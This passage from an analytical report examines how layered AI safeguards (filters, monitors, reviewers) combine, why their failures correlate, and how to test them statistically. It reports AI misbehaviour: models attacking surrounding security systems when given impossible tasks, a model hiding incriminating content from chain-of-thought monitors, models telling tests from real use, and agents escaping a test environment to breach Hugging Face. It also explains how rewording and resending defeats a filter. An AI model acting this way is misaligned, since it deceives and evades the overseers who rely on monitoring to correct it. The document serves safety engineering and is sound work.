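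The division of responsibility assumes that when several flags are each sufficient, each one is a cause. Schaffer defends that view in *Overdetermining Causes* for two rocks that shatter a window at the same moment. On the alternative view, the rocks are a cause only together, and nobody could credit A or B separately for a request that both flagged.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using degrees of responsibility to assess fault tolerance. A system is fragile if an outcome depends entirely on one component. For 26 of every hundred requests in the table, the system prevents harm, but a single failure would allow it.

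If A, B and C check requests one after another, their responsibility scores depend on how we describe the case. Suppose A blocks a request that B would also have blocked. B has no responsibility, because it never received the request. A's responsibility is 1 if we may imagine A missing the request while B still does nothing. If we reject that as unrealistic, because B would have blocked the request, A's responsibility is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity when two rocks are thrown at a bottle and one hits it just before the other would have. A company using these scores should therefore choose its description before it sees which team benefits.

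### A safeguard that has never been needed

An emergency shutdown system may never be used. If so, it has prevented no accidents, but this does not show that the plant could have done without it.

Chockler and Halpern draw a related distinction between responsibility and blame. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one, chosen at random, has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Before firing, each has an expected responsibility of 1/10, which Chockler and Halpern call the degree of blame. Similarly, a safeguard can have a valuable expected contribution even if it turns out to have done nothing.

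Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in 100 years on average, and the shutdown system fails one time in ten. There is about a 90 percent chance that the system won't be needed in the next decade, but it still reduces the expected number of accidents in that decade from 0.1 to 0.01, so its risk achievement worth is 10. Similarly, in a month with 20 harmful requests, there is a 19 percent chance that A and B will stop them all and leave none for C, but C still prevents an average of 0.8 harms in months with that many requests.

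Nuclear regulators use this forward-looking approach for equipment failures that led to no accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates how likely core damage was, given that certain safety equipment had failed. In the group's simplified example, one of five cooling systems is out of service. The other four can still cool the core, and it is undamaged, but the risk of damage is higher while the fifth system is out.

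These calculations need a miss probability, which can't be estimated from the record of a safeguard that has never been needed. If the plant needed a shutdown once a year on average, the probability of going ten years without needing one would be about 1 in 22,000. Ten years without needing a shutdown are therefore good evidence that the need is rare, but they are no evidence that the shutdown system works, so the system has to be tested.

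If an AI monitor has raised no alarm for a year, there may have been no harmful behaviour, or the monitor may have missed all of it. The company can tell which only by looking for harmful behaviour in some other way or by sending the monitor test cases. An emergency shutdown system that has never been used is easier to interpret, because plant operators usually know if there has been an emergency.

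## How safeguards affect one another

Most of the joint figures so far for A, B and C assume that their misses are independent. If they are not, the three together may stop far fewer than 96 harmful requests in a hundred, even though each works just as well on its own.

### When miss probabilities can be multiplied

The chance that A and B both miss a request is always:

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

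The probability that both safeguards miss is 0.2 × 0.4 only if their misses are independent. Otherwise, B's probability of missing when A has missed differs from its ordinary 0.4.

The individual miss probabilities don't determine how many requests get past both A and B. The number could be anywhere from zero in a hundred, if A and B never miss the same request, to the 20 that a cautious assessor would assume. If their misses are independent, it is four.

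A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause. For three filters, the cause could be a server outage that switches them all off, or a language that none of them can read. Suppose one harmful request in ten is in such a language, so that A, B and C all miss it, while their individual miss probabilities stay at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Of the other 90 requests in every hundred, A then misses 10, B misses 30 and C misses 40. If those misses are independent of one another, the number of the 90 that get past all three is:

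90 × 10/90 × 30/90 × 40/90 ≈ 1.5

Adding the ten in the unreadable language gives about 11.5.

| Harmful requests that get through, out of 100 | All misses independent | One request in ten missed by all |
|---|---|---|
| With A, B and C | 4 | 11.5 |
| Without C | 8 | 13.3 |
| Without B | 10 | 14.4 |
| Without A | 20 | 23.3 |

The three safeguards now cut harm about ninefold instead of 25-fold, so even together they fall short of the tenfold reduction that many engineers use as the threshold for a single protection layer. C, the last safeguard, receives 13.3 of every hundred requests and stops fewer than two of them. Removing C would increase harm by only 16 percent, compared with 100 percent if the safeguards failed independently.

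A weaker safeguard might stop more harmful requests in C's place. Suppose the company replaced C with D, which looks at the sender's account instead of the text. D misses 80 percent of harmful requests, but its misses don't depend on the language or on what A and B miss. About 10.7 harmful requests in a hundred would then get through, fewer than with C. Adding more filters that cannot read the language could never bring the number below ten.

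### Why hard requests get past several filters

The shared cause can be less obvious than a language. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's output. They showed that the programs' failures will be correlated if some inputs are harder than others.

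Imagine all the programs that teams might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on x. If someone picks two of the programs independently, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that people actually send gives:

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at a rate at least equal to the product. The rate equals the product only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs will tend to fail together even if the teams had no contact.

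Suppose that 80 of every 100 harmful requests are easy to catch, and 10 percent of possible filters miss each one. The other 20 are hard, and 60 percent of filters miss each one. The average filter then misses 20 percent of harmful requests. Two filters chosen at random both miss 8 percent (0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6²), twice the 4 percent expected from multiplying their average miss rates. Three filters all miss 4.4 percent, more than five times the expected 0.8 percent.

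Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether there might be a best number of versions to combine by majority vote. In this example, the best number is five. One filter misses 20 percent, a vote among three misses 15.2 percent, and a vote among five misses 14.3 percent. The miss rate starts to rise again with seven voters and returns to 20 percent with a huge number of them. It rises because most filters get the hard requests wrong, so a larger vote makes the wrong result on those requests more certain. Filters that can each block a request alone avoid this problem.

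The result is an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair can overlap less than the product suggests. Testing may also affect the overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. For example, if three teams all repair the misses found by one set of test requests, the remaining gaps will tend to be those the tests did not cover, and all three filters may have them.

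### Filters with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every program from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the failure proportions under the two methods, the same derivation gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

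The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all harmful requests are about weapons and half about fraud. Filters built by one method miss 10 percent of the weapons requests and 30 percent of the fraud requests, and filters built by another method do the reverse, so every filter misses 20 percent overall. The share of harmful requests that gets past two filters is 5 percent if they were built by the same method and 3 percent if they were built by different methods. It would be 4 percent if the two filters' misses were independent.

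Mixing two methods also never does worse than the average of the two same-method pairs, because (θ₁ − θ₂)² cannot be negative. But two methods fail together less often than independent ones would only if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. Two language models that read the same text may both struggle to recognise the same disguise, whereas a limit on requests per user doesn't depend on the text.

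### Twenty-seven programs for one task

These models show how programs could fail together, but they don't measure how often real ones do. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program separately. The program had to determine from simulated radar data whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor.

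Every student received the same specification and 15 worked examples, and was told not to discuss the project with the others. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of tests for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They ran the finished programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

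Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases, including six that never failed. Yet in some cases eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed independently on 1 percent of cases, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together in a million cases would have been less than one in 5,000. In a passage quoted by Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers, Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence model had to be "rejected at the 99% confidence level".

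Varying difficulty is a plausible explanation. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The experiment covered a single problem, and most of the students had only a few months of work experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. But the experiment does not show that redundancy is useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diverse versions are somewhat more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more.

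*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Across 23 models and three programming languages, 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs, across all three languages, made the same geometry mistake. They used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

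A majority vote still helped. Single programs failed 387 cases on average, while groups of three failed an average of 131. Much of that difference came from one program that failed 10,469 cases, since the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting corrected the mistakes of individual programs very well but did little about mistakes that programs shared. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, but the rest got an average of about 416 cases wrong, and the worst got 419 wrong.

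### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Results from one geometry-heavy problem might not apply elsewhere. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve models and 224 programming problems, excluding problems that almost every program solved or almost every program failed. A single program was completely correct 88 percent of the time, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91 percent. This was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The share was only 24 percent when all five programs came from the same model.

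Changing the prompt barely changed how much the failures overlapped, so a company that makes three monitors by giving one model three sets of instructions should not assume that they will fail independently. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size, which is a concern for safeguards that matter most in unusual situations. Nogueira and colleagues calculated what independence would allow by treating all tests of a program as equally hard. Differences in difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee's model includes, may therefore explain part of the shortfall.

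*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so better models may be less diverse.

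This figure does not show how often two filters would both miss a harmful request. A filter gives only two verdicts, so two filters that both miss a harmful request have always given the same wrong answer. If each filter misses 20 of 100 harmful requests, their agreement rate on shared misses is 100%, whether they share four misses or 20. A company needs to know the number of shared misses, which Kim and colleagues deliberately left out of their measure.

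They also found that when one model graded others, it marked wrong answers as right if it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, in some cases especially those from its own company. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the model it watches could fail to catch them for the same reason.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

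When only one of 15 models is correct, a vote fails, but filters in series can still stop a harmful request because it takes only one filter to block it. If the same figures held for filters reading harmful requests, which nobody has shown, only 1.6 percent of those requests would get past all 15. As with any series of filters, there would also be more false alarms.

### Failure conditions that training methods share

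Safeguards against harmful behaviour can overlap even if they work in different ways. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They considered seven "failure modes", conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. These include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, AI systems that pretend to have the right goals, and several AI systems colluding against their overseers.

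Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on ratings from an AI system, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three are exposed to five of the seven conditions, and that the two without direct human ratings are also exposed to collusion. Using all three together may therefore add less protection than it seems.

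Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that is associated with concepts such as honesty. The only condition in Dung and Mai's table that clearly threatens both is a system behaving well in training but dangerously in new situations. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it is less reliable than one that fails in the same conditions. The comparison of C with D, the safeguard that looks at accounts, supports this advice.

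The analysis rests on judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some of the judgements are unsettled within the paper. For iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, Dung and Mai rule out deception and collusion as problems in their table, but write in the discussion that the systems may be prone to both. Techniques that share a failure condition also won't necessarily fail together. Two techniques might each have a 10 percent chance of failing when capabilities jump, but whether one fails after the jump could still be independent of whether the other does. The paper also doesn't cover monitors and filters, so it can suggest what to look for in them but isn't evidence of how they perform.

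### The Swiss cheese picture

People often illustrate layered protection with slices of Swiss cheese, an image that Dung and Mai trace to James Reason. Each slice is a safeguard, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Bengio and colleagues adapt the image to AI in their November 2025 update, with slices for training, for safeguards such as filters in the finished product, for monitoring after release, and for society's ability to withstand harm.

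The Swiss cheese picture shows clearly why no layer has to be perfect, but it doesn't show why the holes are where they are. A reader will probably imagine them scattered at random, in which case another slice nearly always covers some of the remaining gaps. But if requests in one language get past every filter, the holes line up because of how people built the filters, and another filter built the same way will have the same hole.

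Holes also suggest fixed gaps, but a filter can miss at random, and one that has switched off is more like a missing slice. An accident in the picture travels in a straight line, whereas an attacker looks for a way around and can try again. Some slices in Bengio and colleagues' version do not block anything by themselves. For example, a watermark can help people trace AI-generated content after its release, but somebody still has to act on that information.

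The most misleading feature of the Swiss cheese model may be that its slices never affect one another. Adding a slice cannot enlarge the holes in the others, so in the model an extra safeguard never makes the system less safe.

### When a safeguard lowers safety

A new safeguard can weaken an old one by producing false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 80 percent of harmful incidents, and reviewers deal correctly with 90 percent of the alarms about them, so the system stops 72 percent of incidents. The company adds a second monitor, which raises detection to 92 percent but triples the number of alarms. If the extra work tires the reviewers and they deal correctly with only 60 percent of the alarms about real incidents, the system stops 55 percent. The second monitor helps only if the reviewers deal correctly with more than 78 percent of those alarms. Testing the monitors without the reviewers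 would not reveal this problem.

A safeguard may also lead people to take less care elsewhere. After the company installs C, the team responsible for A might raise its blocking threshold to reduce false alarms. If the misses are independent and A's miss probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the three safeguards let through eight harmful requests in a hundred, as many as A and B did before C was installed. C's benefit would also disappear if the number of harmful requests doubled, perhaps because the company now offers the system to riskier customers.

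A safeguard with miss probability *m* reduces harm only if everything else gets worse by a factor of less than 1/*m*. That factor is 2 for C and 100 for a safeguard that misses one demand in a hundred. For a safeguard that misses 90 percent of demands, it is only 1.11, so an increase of about 11 percent in the number of harmful requests would cancel the benefit. Because weak safeguards are the easiest to cancel out, a company that adds one should be especially careful not to relax anything else. Only observation can show whether people do relax when they have more safeguards, and by how much.

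A safeguard can also cause harm by acting. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that compares two programs and turns the signals red if they disagree. A stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. On the Airbus A310, a large disagreement between the two programs controlling the slats and flaps, which are movable parts of the wings, disconnects the system after a delay. This is acceptable because backup procedures allow a safe landing. Eckhardt and Lee, by contrast, assumed that critical functions would have no safe state to fall back on, so they counted even a detected failure as a failure.

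Whether an AI system can be stopped safely depends on what it is doing. Stopping a chatbot in the middle of an answer rarely hurts anyone, but stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave both the old and the new system incomplete. Suppose a guard monitors 10,000 such agent tasks, of which 100 would cause harm. It halts half of the harmful tasks and mistakenly halts 99 of the others, or 1 percent. If half of those mistaken halts do as much damage as a harmful task, the guard prevents 50 harms and causes about 50 others.

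This is why the response to an alarm needs as much design as the alarm. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) deal with recovery actions separately and call for a justification of how the guards combine. Knight and Leveson warn, drawing on hardware engineering, that redundancy can reduce reliability because a system with more components has more that can fail.

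### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, the co-author of the 1986 experiment, later became a pioneer of system safety, a discipline that looks for hazards in how technology, people and organisations work together. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies her ideas to AI. On this view, safety belongs to the whole system, so no model or filter is safe by itself. Reliability differs from safety because a reliable part does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong, or may be harmless only while the other parts behave in a certain way.

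A system can fail without any part being faulty. Suppose a filter has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping a harmful request on each attempt, and an AI agent's software rewords and resends any blocked request, up to five attempts in all. The filter meets its specification, and so does the resending software, which is meant to deal with network errors and false alarms. Together they let through 67 percent of harmful requests. An unreliable system can also be safe, as when a chatbot crashes every hour but the crashes don't endanger anyone.

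Dobbe complains that people in AI confuse safety with the reliability of models and then try to fix the models with technical measures. Leveson's definition of system safety covers design, management and procedures, and the discipline also includes managers' attitudes, the effects of the law and even public opinion.

Leveson's argument is compatible with the reply that the reliability of parts still matters a great deal. If the filter stopped 95 percent of attempts instead of 80 percent, only 23 percent of the resent requests would get through. The argument is only against inferring that a system is safe because its parts are reliable. It is consistent with the claim that C makes this system safer, as long as nobody assumes that C will do the same in another one.

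A more serious objection is that if safety depends on everything from a program's code to public opinion, no assessor can ever finish the analysis, and a company could use that as an excuse for measuring nothing. The argument seems most useful for deciding what a test should cover. A test of the filter should include the resending software and the people who answer alarms, since they change how often harm occurs. It can leave out public opinion until there is reason to think it affects the result.

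### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go much further and argue that safety measures for AI may make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall anyway, and from higher up. Their argument about AI has four premises:

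- a safety failure will certainly occur;
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be;
- safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure; and
- people should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument concludes that people should not provide the safety measures. "Failure" here means roughly an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle whose premises deserve scrutiny. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these do not help the instruments become more dangerous.

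Cappelen and colleagues disagree with optimists who deny that failure is certain. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction does not. Even if AI systems became equally good at protecting and harming, a temporary imbalance could be enough to cause a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect forever. Dung and Mai also accept that safety measures are fallible, but they conclude that people need several safety techniques with different weaknesses.

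The certainty of failure matters to the argument. Suppose that each year an AI system has a 50 percent chance of causing its first disaster, and that the damage it would do grows by 20 percent a year. The expected damage is then 1.25 times that of a disaster in the first year. A safeguard that halves the yearly chance delays the disaster by two years on average, but doubles the expected damage to 2.5 times that amount. The argument therefore holds in this example, where a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

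Now suppose that after every year without a disaster, there is a one-in-three chance that the danger ends for good, perhaps because people learn to make such systems safe or stop building them. The same safeguard then reduces the expected damage from 0.83 to 0.63. With 20 percent growth, the safeguard reduces expected damage if the yearly chance that the danger ends is above one in six, and increases it if the chance is lower. So the argument depends on whether delaying a disaster gives people a realistic chance to end the danger before the stakes grow too large, which can't be settled by showing that no safeguard is perfect.

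Another reply is to limit the damage from failures instead of preventing them. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they doubt that such measures could cope with the largest disasters, which may be irreversible, and worry that they might also delay failures until AI is more powerful. They accept that some measures can both delay a failure and limit its damage, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab as she fell.

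According to the remaining replies, the first failure may be worse, but everything that happens should be counted. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, doing so is clearly right, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. They answer that AI may be different, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway, and preventing early accidents might attract investment that makes a catastrophe happen sooner. They admit that this case is complicated. Their answer also makes the argument less certain, because it now depends on a prediction about how investors and developers will react.

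Others might say that a bad failure would teach people to prevent the next one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to each new climb. This reply is too hasty if people learn enough from the first fall to make the second climb different. However, people can also learn from small early failures, which safety measures tend to prevent.

For a filter like C, the third premise is usually the doubtful one. Blocking a request for help with fraud today does not make tomorrow's fraud worse. The premise becomes plausible if the company treats C's success as a reason to release a more powerful model sooner. The extra danger then comes from the release, which the company could delay while keeping C.

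## Estimating the contribution of AI monitors and filters

The company in the example knows how often A, B and C miss and how much their misses overlap, but a real company has to measure both. Testing C by itself is not enough, because C could stop half of all harmful requests and still add nothing if A and B already stop the same ones.

### Switching every layer on and off

A company can find out what C adds by sending the same requests through the system with every combination of safeguards switched on and off. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of test an ablation. Three safeguards have 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, combinations. Suppose the company uses 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the errors are independent, and each safeguard wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. The average results would be:

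| Safeguards switched on | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| A | 200 | 10 |
| B | 400 | 10 |
| C | 500 | 10 |
| A and B | 80 | 20 |
| A and C | 100 | 20 |
| B and C | 200 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 30 |

By itself, C stops 500 harmful requests. Added to A and B, it stops another 40 and blocks ten more harmless ones. These last two figures are the ones to weigh when deciding whether to keep C. If 70 harmful requests got through in the last row instead of 40, C would be stopping only ten more, and the company would know that C tends to miss the same requests as A and B. The eight rows are also enough to calculate Shapley values.

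The number of combinations doubles with each extra safeguard, so ten safeguards have 1,024. The company can instead test all ten together, none of them, each one alone, and each set of nine, which takes only 22 runs. These tests can miss cases where either of two safeguards makes up for the loss of the other, so the company should also try removing them in pairs, which takes another 45 runs.

For filters, the company can often avoid rerunning anything by using observation-only mode, in which each filter records its verdict but blocks nothing. One pass then produces three verdicts for every request, from which the company can work out the results for all eight combinations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes preparations for releasing the AI model GPT-6 Astra, reports using this mode in one test, though the aim was to see how the model behaved without interference.

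The shortcut fails if one layer changes what another receives. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the answers that an output filter has to read. A sender whose request fails may reword it, and reviewers may work differently when they get fewer alarms. In these cases, the company has to test the layers together.

Whichever method it uses, the company should keep each safeguard's verdict on each request, because totals do not show how many misses A and B share. If a safeguard can give different verdicts on the same request, the company should also send each request several times to distinguish random misses from consistent ones.

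### How many requests to send

In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, C would stop about 40 that A and B both miss. The number would vary by chance, falling between about 28 and 52 in 95 percent of such tests. To measure C's added 4 percent to within half a percentage point, the company would need about 5,900 requests.

If the company tested the system with C on one set of requests and without C on another, it would need about 2,900 requests in each set to match the precision of testing both versions on the same 1,000. One set might happen to be harder than the other, and the company could mistake that difference for an effect of C.

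These numbers apply to harmful requests. The company also needs to test the filter on harmless requests. These should include some that look suspicious, such as a chemistry student's homework question, because a filter that allows every cake recipe may still block many harmless chemistry questions.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a safeguard stops all 300 harmful requests in a test. Its miss probability need not be zero. If it were 1 percent, and the trials were independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss probability is below about 1 percent. For n trials without a miss, the upper bound p comes from:

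(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 95 percent means that a safeguard that misses 1 percent of requests or more will pass this test at most about one time in twenty. The chance that this particular safeguard is good enough also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it may not be 95 percent.

A test can include some misses and still support the same bound, if it is longer:

| Misses in the test | Requests needed to show a miss probability below 1% |
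|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Good safeguards often fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses only 0.5 percent of requests, half the allowed rate, would catch all 300 test requests only 22 percent of the time. The company may then be tempted to test again with new requests. If it allows itself ten attempts, a safeguard that misses 1 percent has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. The company therefore has to decide on the number of attempts in advance and report all of them.

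OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard or impossible tasks that might tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The difference is large, but the upper bound on Astra's rate depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 30 independent tests would give an upper bound of 9.5 percent, and no attempts in 300 would give a bound of 1 percent. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

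### Misses that two good layers share

Three weak safeguards are fairly easy to test together, because all three miss 4 percent of requests and even a small test will turn up some of these joint misses. Strong safeguards are harder to test. Suppose two filters each miss 1 percent of requests. If their misses are independent, both miss one request in 10,000, but if they always miss the same requests, both miss one in 100. If the misses were independent, a test of 300 requests would produce an average of 0.03 joint misses. Even if joint misses were ten times as common, the test would have about a 74 percent chance of showing none.

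To show with 95 percent confidence that both miss the same request no more than once in 10,000 requests, the company would need about 30,000 requests without a joint miss. To estimate the joint rate to within a fifth of its value, it would need nearly a hundred joint misses, or almost a million requests at that rate. The same precision for A, B and C together would take about 2,300 requests.

A company can make less use of the more expensive of two layers by testing it only on what the cheaper layer misses. Suppose a cheap filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests and a human reviewer sees what it lets through. The company can send 30,000 harmful requests to the filter and pass only the 300 or so that it misses to the reviewer. If the reviewer catches all 300, the reviewer's miss probability for such requests is below about 1 percent, so the joint miss probability is below roughly one in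 10,000. The reviewer must be tested on requests that the filter actually missed, because the reviewer's success rate on ordinary harmful requests could be much higher.

OpenAI samples its misses in a similar way. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, its monitoring starts with lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns inside a model and send anything suspicious to an AI reviewer. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the classifiers do not flag. (Some sensitive traffic skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewer.)

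Suppose the classifiers leave a million items unflagged and the reviewer checks a sample of 50,000. If it finds ten real problems, the best estimate is 200 in the whole million, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 100 to 370. This counts only problems that the reviewer recognises. If it recognises half of them, the true number is nearer 400, and the company can't detect the other half from the sample. To estimate how much both layers miss, the company needs cases that it already knows to be harmful, such as ones it planted.

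### When a bound stops applying

A statistical bound applies only to the kinds of requests tested. Suppose the 300 requests were all in English, but 5 percent of the harmful requests in real use are in other languages. Even if the filter caught all 300, it might miss every harmful request in another language. The company could claim only that the probability of a miss is below about 6 percent, which allows for missing 1 percent of the English requests and all of the others. Testing another 3,000 English requests would lower that limit only to about 5 percent.

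Tests of monitors have an added problem, because the AI model being monitored may behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. The share of misbehaviour a monitor catches in tests may therefore differ from the share it catches in real use. This is less of a problem for a filter that reads people's requests, because a person writes the request whether or not the model suspects a test.

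An update can also invalidate the result. A filter that passed in March and was retrained in April is, for statistical purposes, a different filter. Changing the model that a monitor watches can have the same effect, even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could therefore have a higher miss probability with Astra than with Sol.

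Repeating old tests after an update is worthwhile but does not restore the bound. If engineers have already fixed the gaps those tests revealed, a perfect score may show only that the fixes still work. OpenAI partly dealt with this when it tested whether Astra refuses prompts written to get around its training, because half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that had not helped produce the training data.

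### From alarm to action

Because a monitor prevents harm only if its alarm leads to action, its protection depends on two probabilities:

Protection = P(detects the incident) × P(response comes in time, given detection)

If a monitor detects 90 percent of incidents and half of those get a timely response, 45 percent of incidents (0.9 × 0.5) are stopped before they do harm. Out of 100 incidents, 10 go undetected, 45 are detected but do not get a timely response, and 45 are stopped. Perfect detection would raise the protection only to 50 percent, whereas a timely response to 90 percent of detected incidents would raise it to 81 percent.

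A response is timely only if the time before the alarm, the time to decide and the time to stop the activity add up to less than the time the harm takes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's targets for its own research. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Up to an hour may therefore pass before anyone stops the activity. If half of all incidents did their damage within that hour, a monitor that detected 90 percent of all incidents would give the 45 percent protection in the example.

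When staff are unsure, the rule sensibly errs toward an unnecessary pause rather than a missed incident. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Making that step faster would save almost no time while the decision takes half an hour. An automatic pause would remove the wait, but every false alarm would then interrupt somebody's work.

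Multiplying the two average rates can also mislead. Suppose half of all incidents are slow enough to stop and half are too fast. If the monitor detects every slow incident and 80 percent of the fast ones, it detects 90 percent overall, and staff can stop 50 percent of all incidents. If it detects every fast incident and 80 percent of the slow ones, it still detects 90 percent, but staff can stop only 40 percent. Multiplying the averages gives 45 percent in both cases. A safer method is to stage harmless drills without warning and record how many the staff stop in time, which measures detection and response together.

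A monitor also has to be running to contribute to safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a report in Spanish, OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active in those tests. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have prevented the incident, but they were not switched on during the tests.

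OpenAI has greatly extended its monitoring, but coverage is still uneven. According to its system card, the misalignment monitor can pause a conversation with Astra in some products, but for certain requests from other companies' software it can only send an alert. The monitor does not cover one older interface, in which the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. If a monitor covered 80 percent of incidents and otherwise performed as in the example, protection would fall from 45 to 36 percent.

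OpenAI later replayed its records of the July incident with an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to respond. But the replay covered only one incident, which OpenAI already knew about when it expanded the system, and nobody had to act on the alert. Diario TI adds that no independent validation of the exercise has been published. At 95 percent confidence, one success in one trial is compatible with a miss probability of up to 95 percent.

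A real incident in September is better evidence that the parts can work together. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The incident shows that the monitor and reviewer can respond quickly, but not how often they do.

### What published evaluations measure

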